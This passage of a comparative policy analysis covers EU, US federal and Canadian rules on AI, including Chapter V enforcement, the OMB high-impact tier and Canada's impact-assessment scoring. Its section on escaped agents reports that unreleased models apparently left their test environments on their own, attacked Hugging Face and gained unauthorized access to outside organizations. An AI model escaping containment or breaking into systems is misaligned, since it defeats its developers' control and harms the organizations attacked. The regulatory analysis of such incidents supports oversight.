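The strength of these powers is disputed. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told the news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. The wording of Article 93 weighs against his first claim, since it covers restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model. But the Commission has to request these steps from the provider, and its means of enforcing a request is a fine. The provider also can't recall a model whose parameters thousands of people have already downloaded.

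### Escaped agents and the research exemption

The first big test of Chapter V concerns unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

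Over the following weeks the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the model rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

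On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings, and it has not accused either company of breaking the law.

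If it goes ahead, the companies' obvious defense is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. Scannell thinks the exclusion clearly covers both incidents and that lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping from tests. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told MLex that if the exemption is that broad, the Act needs an update.

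In one of the Commission's replies, an unnamed official told Euronews that it won't police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but the exemption ends when a provider makes the model available, and a model that breaks into someone's servers hasn't really been supplied to their owner. Article 2(8) does leave "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but that phrase refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory, and these attacks were unplanned.

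The Commission has also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. This reading has more support in the law. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model is on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

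In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written at the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) takes a similar view but says that testing a model before a company starts using it internally is probably still exempt. A case might therefore depend on whether staff were already using the escaped model in their daily work. It might also depend on where those staff were, because putting a system into service for one's own use covers only use in the EU, and both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco.

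A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means small-scale work under controlled conditions. On that reading, the exemption would be little help to a company that lost control of its model or intended to sell it later.

Article 55 is probably the Commission's most promising route, because its duties cover risks that stem from a model's development. If a company later released one of these models in the EU, the Commission could ask whether it had properly assessed the risk of an escape beforehand, without having to treat the escape itself as a release. Bloomberg's sources similarly described the possible breach as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This route would not work for a model that never reaches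 the EU market. The incidents also happened before 2 August, so the duties already applied but the Commission did not yet have the power to fine.

### What the model tier catches and misses

Classification by use would not have covered these incidents, because the models were being tested and had no customer and no intended purpose on the Act's list. Escaping from a developer, like most of the large-scale dangers that the Commission names, is not a use that any product is sold for. Chapter V can cover these dangers because it starts from what a model can do. It also gives the work to the company that trained the model, which can test it once, rather than to the thousands of firms that build products with it. The provider of the model behind an office chatbot has to look for these dangers whether or not the chatbot is marketed for hiring.

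Specialized models are harder to place in the systemic-risk tier. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a model that designs proteins and could make it easier to develop biological weapons. Limiting who can use it would be a natural precaution, but the Act would require this only if ESM3 were in the systemic-risk tier, which the paper concludes doesn't seem possible under the current rules. Part of the reason is that the Commission's guidance gives an indicator for general-purpose models that mentions language, images and video but not proteins. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can apply it only to a model that is already general-purpose.

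The Act also barely addresses weak models with wide permissions. Suppose a freight company connects a small open model, trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, to the company's email and bank account so the model can pay invoices without approval. The model's developer has only the light duties of the lower level, and the open license removes some of those. The freight company did no training, so it isn't the model's provider. Paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list. One convincing fraudulent email could empty the account, yet the agent is in neither strict tier. If the company instead used one of the most advanced models just to draft replies for its staff to check, that model would be in the systemic-risk tier.

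Designation under Annex XIII would not help much, even though its criteria include a model's tools and autonomy. Designation applies to a model wherever it is used, not to one company's installation of it. The Commission might designate the small model if enough businesses adopted it, but the new duties would fall on the developer, who has no control over what the freight company allows its agent to do.

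## US civilian agencies: from rights- and safety-impacting to high-impact uses

The US rules for civilian agencies place duties on the agency that uses an AI system, whoever built it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets these rules in memoranda to agency heads. The memoranda create no rights for the public, so a rejected job applicant can't rely on them in court.

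### Two strict tiers in 2024

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, created two strict tiers, and a use could fall into both. An AI tool was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic government assets.

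OMB added two lists of 14 entries each to these definitions. It presumed that AI on the first list was safety-impacting and that AI on the second was rights-impacting. The first list included AI that controlled electrical grids, moved vehicles or chose when to call first responders. The second included AI used to forecast crime, screen tenants, hire and fire staff, or recommend who should have custody of a child. Medical diagnosis was on both lists.

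A tool was on a list if the agency used it "to control or significantly influence" the outcome, an easier test to meet than principal basis. If a hiring panel considers an AI score along with references, interviews and a written exercise, the score may well significantly influence the result without being a principal basis for it. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior post that OMB required every agency to fill, could take a listed tool out of the strict tiers. The officer had to document a risk assessment of the specific tool and its context, report to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

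Some of the 208 public comments on the draft asked for either a complete list of consequential decisions or graded tiers like the EU's. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to the comments, rejected both. OMB argued that federal agencies do too many different things for a list to be complete, and that risk depends so heavily on context that one label for a use across all agencies would be a poor guide. Unlike the EU's list of high-risk uses, the US lists are therefore not exhaustive, and an unlisted use is still in a strict tier if it meets the definition.

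Before using a tool in either tier, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the tool in realistic conditions and get an evaluation from an office that had not helped develop it. It then had to monitor the tool, train the staff who used it, give the public notice and review the risks at least once a year. For rights-impacting tools, it also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, consult the people affected, and tell them when the tool's use led to a decision against them. Where practicable, affected people could opt out of the AI or ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

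Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt these practices or stop using the tool. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

### One tier since April 2025

The new administration replaced this scheme four months after the deadline. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, has a single strict tier, high-impact AI. A use belongs there if the AI's "output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

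- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tiers | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
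| Listed purposes | 28, in two lists | 15, in one list |
| A listed tool counts if it | Controls or significantly influences the outcome | Is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who can rule that a listed tool is not in the tier | The Chief AI Officer, after a risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on four conditions |
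| People affected | Notice, human reconsideration and a chance to opt out | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Much of the old scheme remains. Agencies must still test a tool and assess its impact before using it, have someone who was not involved in developing the tool review the assessment, monitor the tool, train its users and provide human oversight. The assessment must now also cover costs and savings, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. As before, an agency must safely stop using the AI if the use does not comply.

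*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a comparison of the two memos for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that appeals after the fact have replaced the duty to look for and reduce discrimination. Agencies must still document likely effects on civil rights and what they plan to do about unlawful discrimination. The wording of the waiver standard hasn't changed, though Langevin considers the new standard more permissive. Both memos let a Chief AI Officer waive a practice on the same two grounds and forbid the officer to delegate the decision.

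The shorter list no longer includes elections, emotion detection, child custody or most uses in education. These uses can still be high-impact, because the list is not exhaustive and the definition still covers areas such as access to education. But agencies now have to identify them without relying on the list.

The new wording of the presumption may matter more than the missing entries. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, describes a change from tools that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to tools that are "the principal basis" for them. That is true of the lists, but both 2024 definitions already used "principal basis". Under the 2024 memo, a tool that strongly influenced hiring was in the tier until the Chief AI Officer showed otherwise. Under the 2025 memo, the presumption covers a listed tool only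 if it "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency has to work out most of whether the tool is high-impact before the presumption applies. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact.

The exemption for pilots is also new. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks it, people can choose whether to take part when possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum size or length. In 2024, OMB encouraged pilots, with safeguards, as a last stage of testing. It exempted only tools that an agency was evaluating before a purchase or testing to meet the requirements.

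### The principal-basis test and the office chatbot

M-25-21 has no category for general-purpose systems. OMB applies its rules to the AI function rather than the whole system containing it, and tells agencies to evaluate "the AI's specific output". Each use of a chatbot therefore has its own classification, and the product as a whole is neither high-impact nor exempt, even if 10,000 employees use it. An agency that only drafts letters with the chatbot has none of the high-impact duties. By contrast, under paragraph 12 of the EU's draft guidelines, the same product could be high-risk for every customer.

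The manager in the earlier example, who asks an office chatbot for the best three of ten job applicants, could also work at a federal agency. Whether the use is high-impact would then depend on what the manager does with the answer, even if the software, the request and the answer are the same. If the manager reads all ten applications, chooses, and then checks the choice against the chatbot's answer, the answer isn't a principal basis for the decision. If the manager reads and interviews only the three applicants the chatbot picked, the answer is the only basis for rejecting the other seven, and the use is high-impact.

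The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, so an AI output can count even if the official had other good reasons. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An agency misreads the memo if it leaves a tool out of the tier just because a person makes the final decision.

The test is hard to apply to a chatbot because of timing. An agency has to test a high-impact use and assess its impact before the use begins, but it finds out only afterward how much officials rely on the answers. Reliance may differ between two officials in the same office, and one official may check everything in a quiet week and nothing in a busy one. With a dedicated screening tool, the agency can at least design how officials use it, for instance by hiding the score until the official has read the application, but a general chatbot answers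 whatever anyone types. Reliance will probably grow as models improve, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, so a use could become high-impact without any change to the software.

M-25-21 has little on generative AI. Its definition of AI includes generative AI, and OMB gave agencies 270 days to adopt a generative AI policy that sets terms of acceptable use and enough safeguards to avoid "undue risk". The policy is probably an agency's best way to control the use of a general chatbot. It could forbid staff to use the chatbot for anything on the high-impact list and reserve those tasks for tools the agency has tested. An EU provider can similarly exclude high-risk uses in its terms, but an agency can discipline employees who ignore the ban.

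Critics think the principal-basis test is wrong for most AI, not just chatbots. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the government's AI inventories for Brookings, called it "extremely narrow" in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that whether something is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell" because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

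Covering any use that is part of making a decision would be easier, but for a general chatbot it would cover too much. Officials use chatbots to summarize files, look up rules and tidy the wording of decision letters, all of which are arguably part of making a decision. The "significantly influence" wording of the 2024 lists is a better compromise. An agency can measure influence by having officials decide the same cases with and without the tool and comparing the results. Whether the tool's output was the principal basis for a decision depends on the officials' reasons, which they may not report accurately or even know.

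Both memos use a legal definition of AI that includes "an intelligent software agent", so they cover agents. Agents are easier to classify when they act alone. If an agent cuts off someone's benefit payments without human approval, its output is the only basis for the action, so the use is high-impact.

An agent that prepares decisions for people to make is harder to classify. Suppose an agent works through a backlog of benefit claims, asking some claimants for more documents and moving others to the end of the queue, while a caseworker decides every claim. A claimant at the end of the queue may wait months, though nobody has made a decision about them. OMB's account of AI risks includes this kind of problem, an application that "silently declines to take an action", but that passage describes risks in general and doesn't determine what belongs in the tier. The agency would have to decide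 whether the order of the queue is itself an action with a significant effect on access to benefits, which it probably is if the wait is long.

### The hiring memo of August 2026

The high-impact list includes "pre-employment screening", but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) includes résumé screening and candidate summaries among these uses, as long as the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

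OPM wanted to encourage agencies it thought were holding back on AI. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. In Starr's view, the incentives discourage HR employees from trying AI, because they risk blame if something goes wrong while others get the benefits.

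OPM accepts that a human signature alone doesn't keep a tool from being high-impact. It asks what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI's work, OPM thinks the official's own review justifies the decision and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. Starr's example is checking whether an applicant meets a job's minimum qualifications. The job requirements and the résumé determine the result, and software that highlights the relevant lines only helps the official find them.

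OPM applied this reasoning to common hiring tasks:

| What the AI does | Usually outside the tier if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts job descriptions or interview questions | Officials review, revise and adopt the draft | They adopt it without a documented review |
| Summarizes applications against the eligibility rules | An official reviews the whole application and decides on that evidence | Officials in practice just ratify the AI's output |
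| Recommends whom to reject or refer | The reasons cite the application, and the official records an independent conclusion | The official's reasons only restate the AI's |
| Scores or ranks applicants | An official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace the scores, even if an official certifies them |

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but was worried by the advice on evaluating applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries pointed out that AI can assess, summarize and recommend candidates, strongly influencing who gets the job, without being subject to any of the minimum practices. Agencies have often applied the same reasoning to other tools, concluding that AI is not high-impact if it doesn't make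 the decision itself.

OPM's conditions are stricter than this criticism suggests. A manager who asks an office chatbot for the best three of ten applicants and gets back three names would meet hardly any of the conditions, so that use would be high-impact. An agency that met them all would have an official read every application in full, and the AI would need less testing because someone would be checking its work. Agencies must still validate their assessments, apply veterans' preference correctly and let rejected applicants ask for reconsideration.

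The conditions take away much of the time that AI is supposed to save. An office with 500 applications and an 80-day target has little reason to buy screening software if its staff must read all 500. OPM seems to recognize this, because it also wants agencies to establish a screening tool's accuracy by "sampling and quality assurance sufficient to support the official's reliance". But an official who relies on the AI's summary because earlier samples were accurate is using it as a main ground for the decision. OPM also expects that the official would reach the same result from the source documents, which nobody can know without reviewing them.

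A written record also cannot prove that an official judged independently. An official who has already seen the AI's ranking can support it by citing real lines from a résumé that the AI selected. The 2024 memo called this "automation bias" and required agencies to train staff against it. The 2025 memo also requires training but does not use the term.

OPM's memo does not change the tier. OPM consulted OMB in developing its views but does not present them as OMB's official determinations. Agencies have to make their own determinations, and M-25-21 takes precedence in any conflict. M-25-21 was therefore still in force in late August 2026, and OMB does not appear to have replaced or amended it since.

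### Rules for the language model itself

OMB has added one set of rules that does not depend on use. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, covers any large language model that an agency buys, "regardless of the manner in which the LLM will be deployed", including models inside other software. It carries out the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order's two principles, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be politically neutral unless a user prompts them otherwise.

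An agency must write these principles into new contracts and get at least four things from the seller: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system (often called a model card), user guides and a way to report bad answers. Sellers that refuse to correct a violation can lose the contract. Agencies also had until March 2026 to set up a process for their staff to report violations. Models obtained under a free open-source license are exempt, though OMB expects agencies to check them before use. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

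M-26-04 sets rules for the model itself, but mostly about accuracy and political bias. It has no computing threshold like the EU's, does not require testing for dangerous abilities, and does not address which tools an agent may use. The planned use still matters, since an agency can ask the seller for more information depending on how it will use the model, including when the model will interact with the public. Model cards can also help agencies meet the high-impact rules, because they often describe known risks and test results, which an agency needs for an impact assessment of a model it did not build.

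In the 2024 memo, OMB encouraged agencies to require testing in their contracts for generative AI, including attacks to find weaknesses and checks for unsafe or deceptive output. M-25-21 has no equivalent passage.

### What the inventories show

Civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, and OMB combines the lists. The latest combined list, for 2025, has 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings reports a 69% increase, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024, so 1,757 is probably an early count. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, largely because it began to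 list research projects.

Agencies marked 445 of their 2025 uses (12.3%) as high-impact, compared with 351 (16.5%) marked as rights- or safety-impacting the year before. Most of the 445 are at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact even though they were on the list of uses presumed to be, about one for every four in the tier. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent version of the data, notes that the 445 do not include these 110.

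Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses between the two years. Of those in a strict tier in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32, or about 15%, did not. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of the 32 use machine learning to sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that weren't in a strict tier in 2024 became high-impact. The new test may exclude a larger share of newer uses, but those have no earlier label for comparison.

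Agencies also have an incentive to interpret the test narrowly, because they must test, assess and monitor any high-impact tool they keep, but can remove the label if an official writes a justification. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their lists around the April 2026 deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. NASA identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided they did not meet the criteria. Some of these changes may simply have been corrections.

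Compliance is hard to judge from outside. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management. That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that agencies skipped the work, since they began publishing their lists in January 2026, more than two months before the deadline for the minimum practices. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs might be taking as much care as before and publishing less about it, though the missing detail had reduced Friedler's confidence.

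Little is public about waivers. Langevin looked at four agencies' compliance plans, most of them from fall 2025. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, had not disclosed whether they had any waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, did not expect to grant any, and the small agency was still writing its procedure for them. Agencies did not have to publish their waivers until April 2026, so not disclosing them in 2025 broke no rule. Langevin's larger worry is that each agency is designing its own process, and that the result will depend more on its staff and budget than on the risks of its work. Langevin cites 2023 research that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies.

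OMB can ask agencies for their records, but it has not committed to any penalty for noncompliance. Commenters on the 2024 memo wanted OMB to make agencies' budgets conditional on compliance, but it declined to commit to that in advance.

Agencies are adopting general chatbots faster than the lists can describe them. Generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. An OMB official said at a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given 10,000 or more employees access to at least one major chatbot. In August 2025, the General Services Administration launched USAi.gov, a platform to bring general-purpose AI to the whole government.

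For 2025, some agencies listed commercial AI products separately for the first time. Chatbots often appear there, alongside the AI features in Adobe's programs and in iPhones. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* similarly has separate files for "individual" and "consolidated" uses for 2025, but only for "individual" uses for 2024. The separate list shows that an agency has a chatbot but may not show what its staff do with it. M-25-21 has no category for agents. The main categories in the combined inventory are fields of work such as science, law enforcement and health, so an agent that processes invoices would probably appear under administration, next to software that does far less on its own.

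A high-impact use that someone starts in a chat window may therefore never reach the inventory. The manager who rejects seven applicants on a chatbot's advice puts the agency in breach of the minimum practices, unless the agency had already tested and assessed that use. The Chief AI Officer would learn of the use only if the manager reported it or somebody checked the chatbot's logs.

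## Canada: a scored questionnaire for automated decisions

Canadian federal departments must assess any automated system that helps to make a decision about a person or a business, even if an official makes the final choice. An official's independent review may lower the system's score but doesn't exempt it from assessment, whereas in the United States such a review can keep a system out of the high-impact tier.

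The rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which departments have had to follow since April 2020. The latest revision dates from June 2025, according to federal slides on the website of NAPPO, a plant protection organization.

### Any part in a decision

The directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that may affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing an application for a benefit, admitting someone to the country, appointing a public servant and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The person affected can be a foreigner abroad or a federal employee.

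Software counts as supporting a decision if it gives an officer a score, a recommendation, a summary or "other information" at any point in the process. This is a much lower bar than the US principal-basis test. If an official reads ten job applications in full and also looks at a chatbot's summary of them, the directive applies, however little the summary mattered.

Canada's rules cover any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, including programs that follow hand-written if-then rules, which the EU AI Act would mostly leave out. Software that only applies a clear legal rule is exempt, such as a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age.

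Similar tools can therefore have a different status:

| Inside the directive | Outside it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers | A chatbot that directs a client to government websites |
| A summary of a client's information for an officer who is deciding on eligibility | A summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the machine worked out | Sorting applications by age or province, as the law lays down |
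| Filtering résumés for the interview stage | Checking a form for empty mandatory fields |

One office chatbot could do most of the things in both columns. As under the US rules, buying it triggers nothing by itself.

The directive covers pilots if their results affect real clients, whereas US agencies can exempt a pilot that meets certain conditions. It excludes only research, and tests on sample data or in an isolated environment. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones they have significantly modified since.

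The directive binds about 97 institutions, but it leaves out some large ones. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays benefits, because of the law that created the agency. It covers the Department of National Defence but not the armed forces, because of how the law defines a department. National security systems are also exempt, but the Government of Canada advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

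### How the answers become a level

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, determines how strict the duties are. The version described on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to mitigate it. Each question has a weight.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
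| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the points for the risk questions. The total is the raw impact score, out of 169.
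2. Add up the points for the mitigation questions, out of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise leave the raw score as it is.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

Suppose a department plans a system that ranks applications for a housing grant, and the department's answers to the risk questions add up to 91 points. That is 54% of 169, which puts the system at level III. The department has consulted the people affected, tested its data for bias and set up a way to appeal, which earns it 62 points for mitigation, the minimum for the deduction. The deduction reduces the 91 points to about 77, or 46%, and moves the system down to level II.

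The deduction is all or nothing, so a department can't lower a system's level further by scoring more than 62 points. It changes the level only when the raw score is just above a boundary. Because it removes 15% of the score rather than 15 percentage points, it can move a system from level III to level II only if the raw score is between 51% and about 59%. A system at 65% stays at level III even if its department takes every precaution on the list.

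Under these weights, a department could give the most serious answer to every question about the decision and its impact and still score only 60 points, which is 36% of the total and puts the system at level II. To reach level III, the system would need points from the questions about data, the algorithm and the project. In practice it will often get them, because a system that makes serious decisions about people usually needs sensitive data about them. But the score combines many answers, so one very serious effect can't determine the level on its own, whereas one can be enough under the EU's list and the US definition.

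A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and publishes the final version on a government website. Carrying out the duties that a level requires doesn't lower the level, but precautions that the department adopts while building the system can earn points when it completes the questionnaire again.

### The duties at each level

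The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat attached these duties to the levels in the 2023 version of the directive:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is involved | None | In plain language, wherever the service is offered | The same, plus published documentation | The same as level III |
| Explanation | General, published | To each client who is refused a benefit or service | The same as level II | The same as level II |
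| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person must make the final decision | The same as level III |
| Approval | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, a department must also test the system for bias before launch, monitor its results, consult its lawyers and tell clients how to challenge a decision. According to the tool's 2026 page, requirements for peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

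The largest step is from level II to level III, where a person has to make the final decision and a senior official has to approve the system. In the housing grant example, whether the department may let the software refuse applicants by itself depends on one mitigation point, so a department that wants full automation has a strong reason to look for that point. The point may reflect a real safeguard, such as a record of how the system reached each result, but none of the mitigation measures replaces a person who looks at the case.

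The 2025 revision probably added to these duties. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would require departments to test for accuracy as well as bias. They would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which a person overrides the system, and use these records to correct problems. Override records are useful for a system that only advises, because if officers almost never disagree with it, either it is very good or they have stopped checking its advice.

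### A questionnaire for one system with one purpose

The questions are written for a project with a known purpose, known clients and one algorithm. They are easy to answer for a program that ranks grant applications, but much harder for an assistant that many programs share. The left column below paraphrases questions from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which contains the wording of the spring 2025 revision.

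| Question | Likely answer for a shared assistant |
|---|---|
| How will you confine the system to the client needs you have identified? | Mostly by instructing staff, since the assistant answers whatever they type |
| Which administrative decisions does it support? | Any that its users happen to be making |
| Are the effects of the decision reversible, and how long do they last? | It depends on the program: a wrongly refused permit is easier to put right than a wrongly refused entry to the country |
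| Are the training data representative of your clients? | Unsure, because the model's developer chose the data |
| Does the algorithm consider protected characteristics, such as race or sex? | Possibly, whenever they appear in the text |
| What proportion of clients will it be applied to? | Unknown |

The questions about the type of model also fit general-purpose models poorly. A department has to say whether its model is "discriminative" or "generative". The examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, two classic statistical methods for sorting items into categories. A language model is also generative, but someone relying on these examples might not realize that.

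Some answers on the questionnaire are the same wherever a department uses a general-purpose model. The model's workings are hard to explain, its input is unstructured text, and a private company collected its training data. The points for these answers set a minimum score for every use. Answers about effects on rights, health and money depend on the use, but the questionnaire has only one set of boxes for them, and an assistant shared across programs would need a separate set for each.

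If the department completed a single assessment based on the most serious use, a clerk who summarizes fishing licence applications might be working with a level III system. A separate assessment for each program fits the directive better, since the questionnaire is about a decision and its clients, but the department would have to answer 106 questions each time.

Not knowing an answer can also lower a department's score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on the risk questions, a department that knows little about a purchased model could end up with a lower raw score than one that has studied it. Some questions now offer "unsure" or "unknown" as an answer, which doesn't necessarily score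 low, but most questions offer neither.

Most departments buy AI systems instead of developing them, a witness told Parliament in testimony published by openparliament.ca. The directive has long given the government the right to access and test proprietary systems that departments license. The 2023 text also required departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of the software. A maker of fraud detection software might agree to that, but the developer of a leading language model, which customers use over the internet, is very unlikely to hand over the model.

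### The pay assistant

Public Services and Procurement Canada used an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* to score a tool that writes text. The tool assists staff who handle federal employees' pay problems, many of them caused by the government's Phoenix pay system. The department first published the assessment in April 2024 and last updated the record in March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

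The assistant works on cases more than a year old, starting with those of employees who temporarily filled a higher-paid job. It collects the data on a case, compares them with collective agreements and pay policies, and writes a summary with advice. For example, it might point out that the salary on file doesn't match the employee's grade. A compensation agent then reviews the summary and decides. The department had found that agents spent an average of 22% less time on each case.

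The assistant had a raw score of 54 points and a mitigation score of 38 points, which brought its current score to 46 points and put it at level II. These scores appear to fit a 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. On that scale, the mitigation deduction lowered the score from 43% to 37% of the maximum. Both are level II, so the deduction did not change the level. The drop from 54 to 46 points confirms that the tool deducts 15% of the raw score.

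In the risk questions, the department scored zero for the algorithm because it answered that the process was neither secret nor difficult to explain. If a language model writes the summaries, as the description suggests, the second answer is hard to defend. The department compared the process to a recipe, but a language model doesn't follow written steps that anyone can read.

The department also expected "little to no impact" on individuals' economic interests, although the tool advises on how much people should be paid. The department's explanation was mainly about savings for the government. More than half of the 54 points came from questions about data.

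Different answers to the algorithm questions would probably not have changed the level. With the deduction, the system would have needed a raw score of about 75 points to reach level III, and those questions were worth only 6 points in total. A few mistakes therefore have little effect on the score, but so does an important fact, such as whether anyone can explain the tool's advice.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a machine-learning tool for employment insurance at level I, with a score of 30 points and no deduction. The department selected "content generation" as the tool's capability. On the form, that category includes sorting and prioritizing content, so searching for it would not reliably find generative AI.

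### Drafting, research and other uses outside the directive

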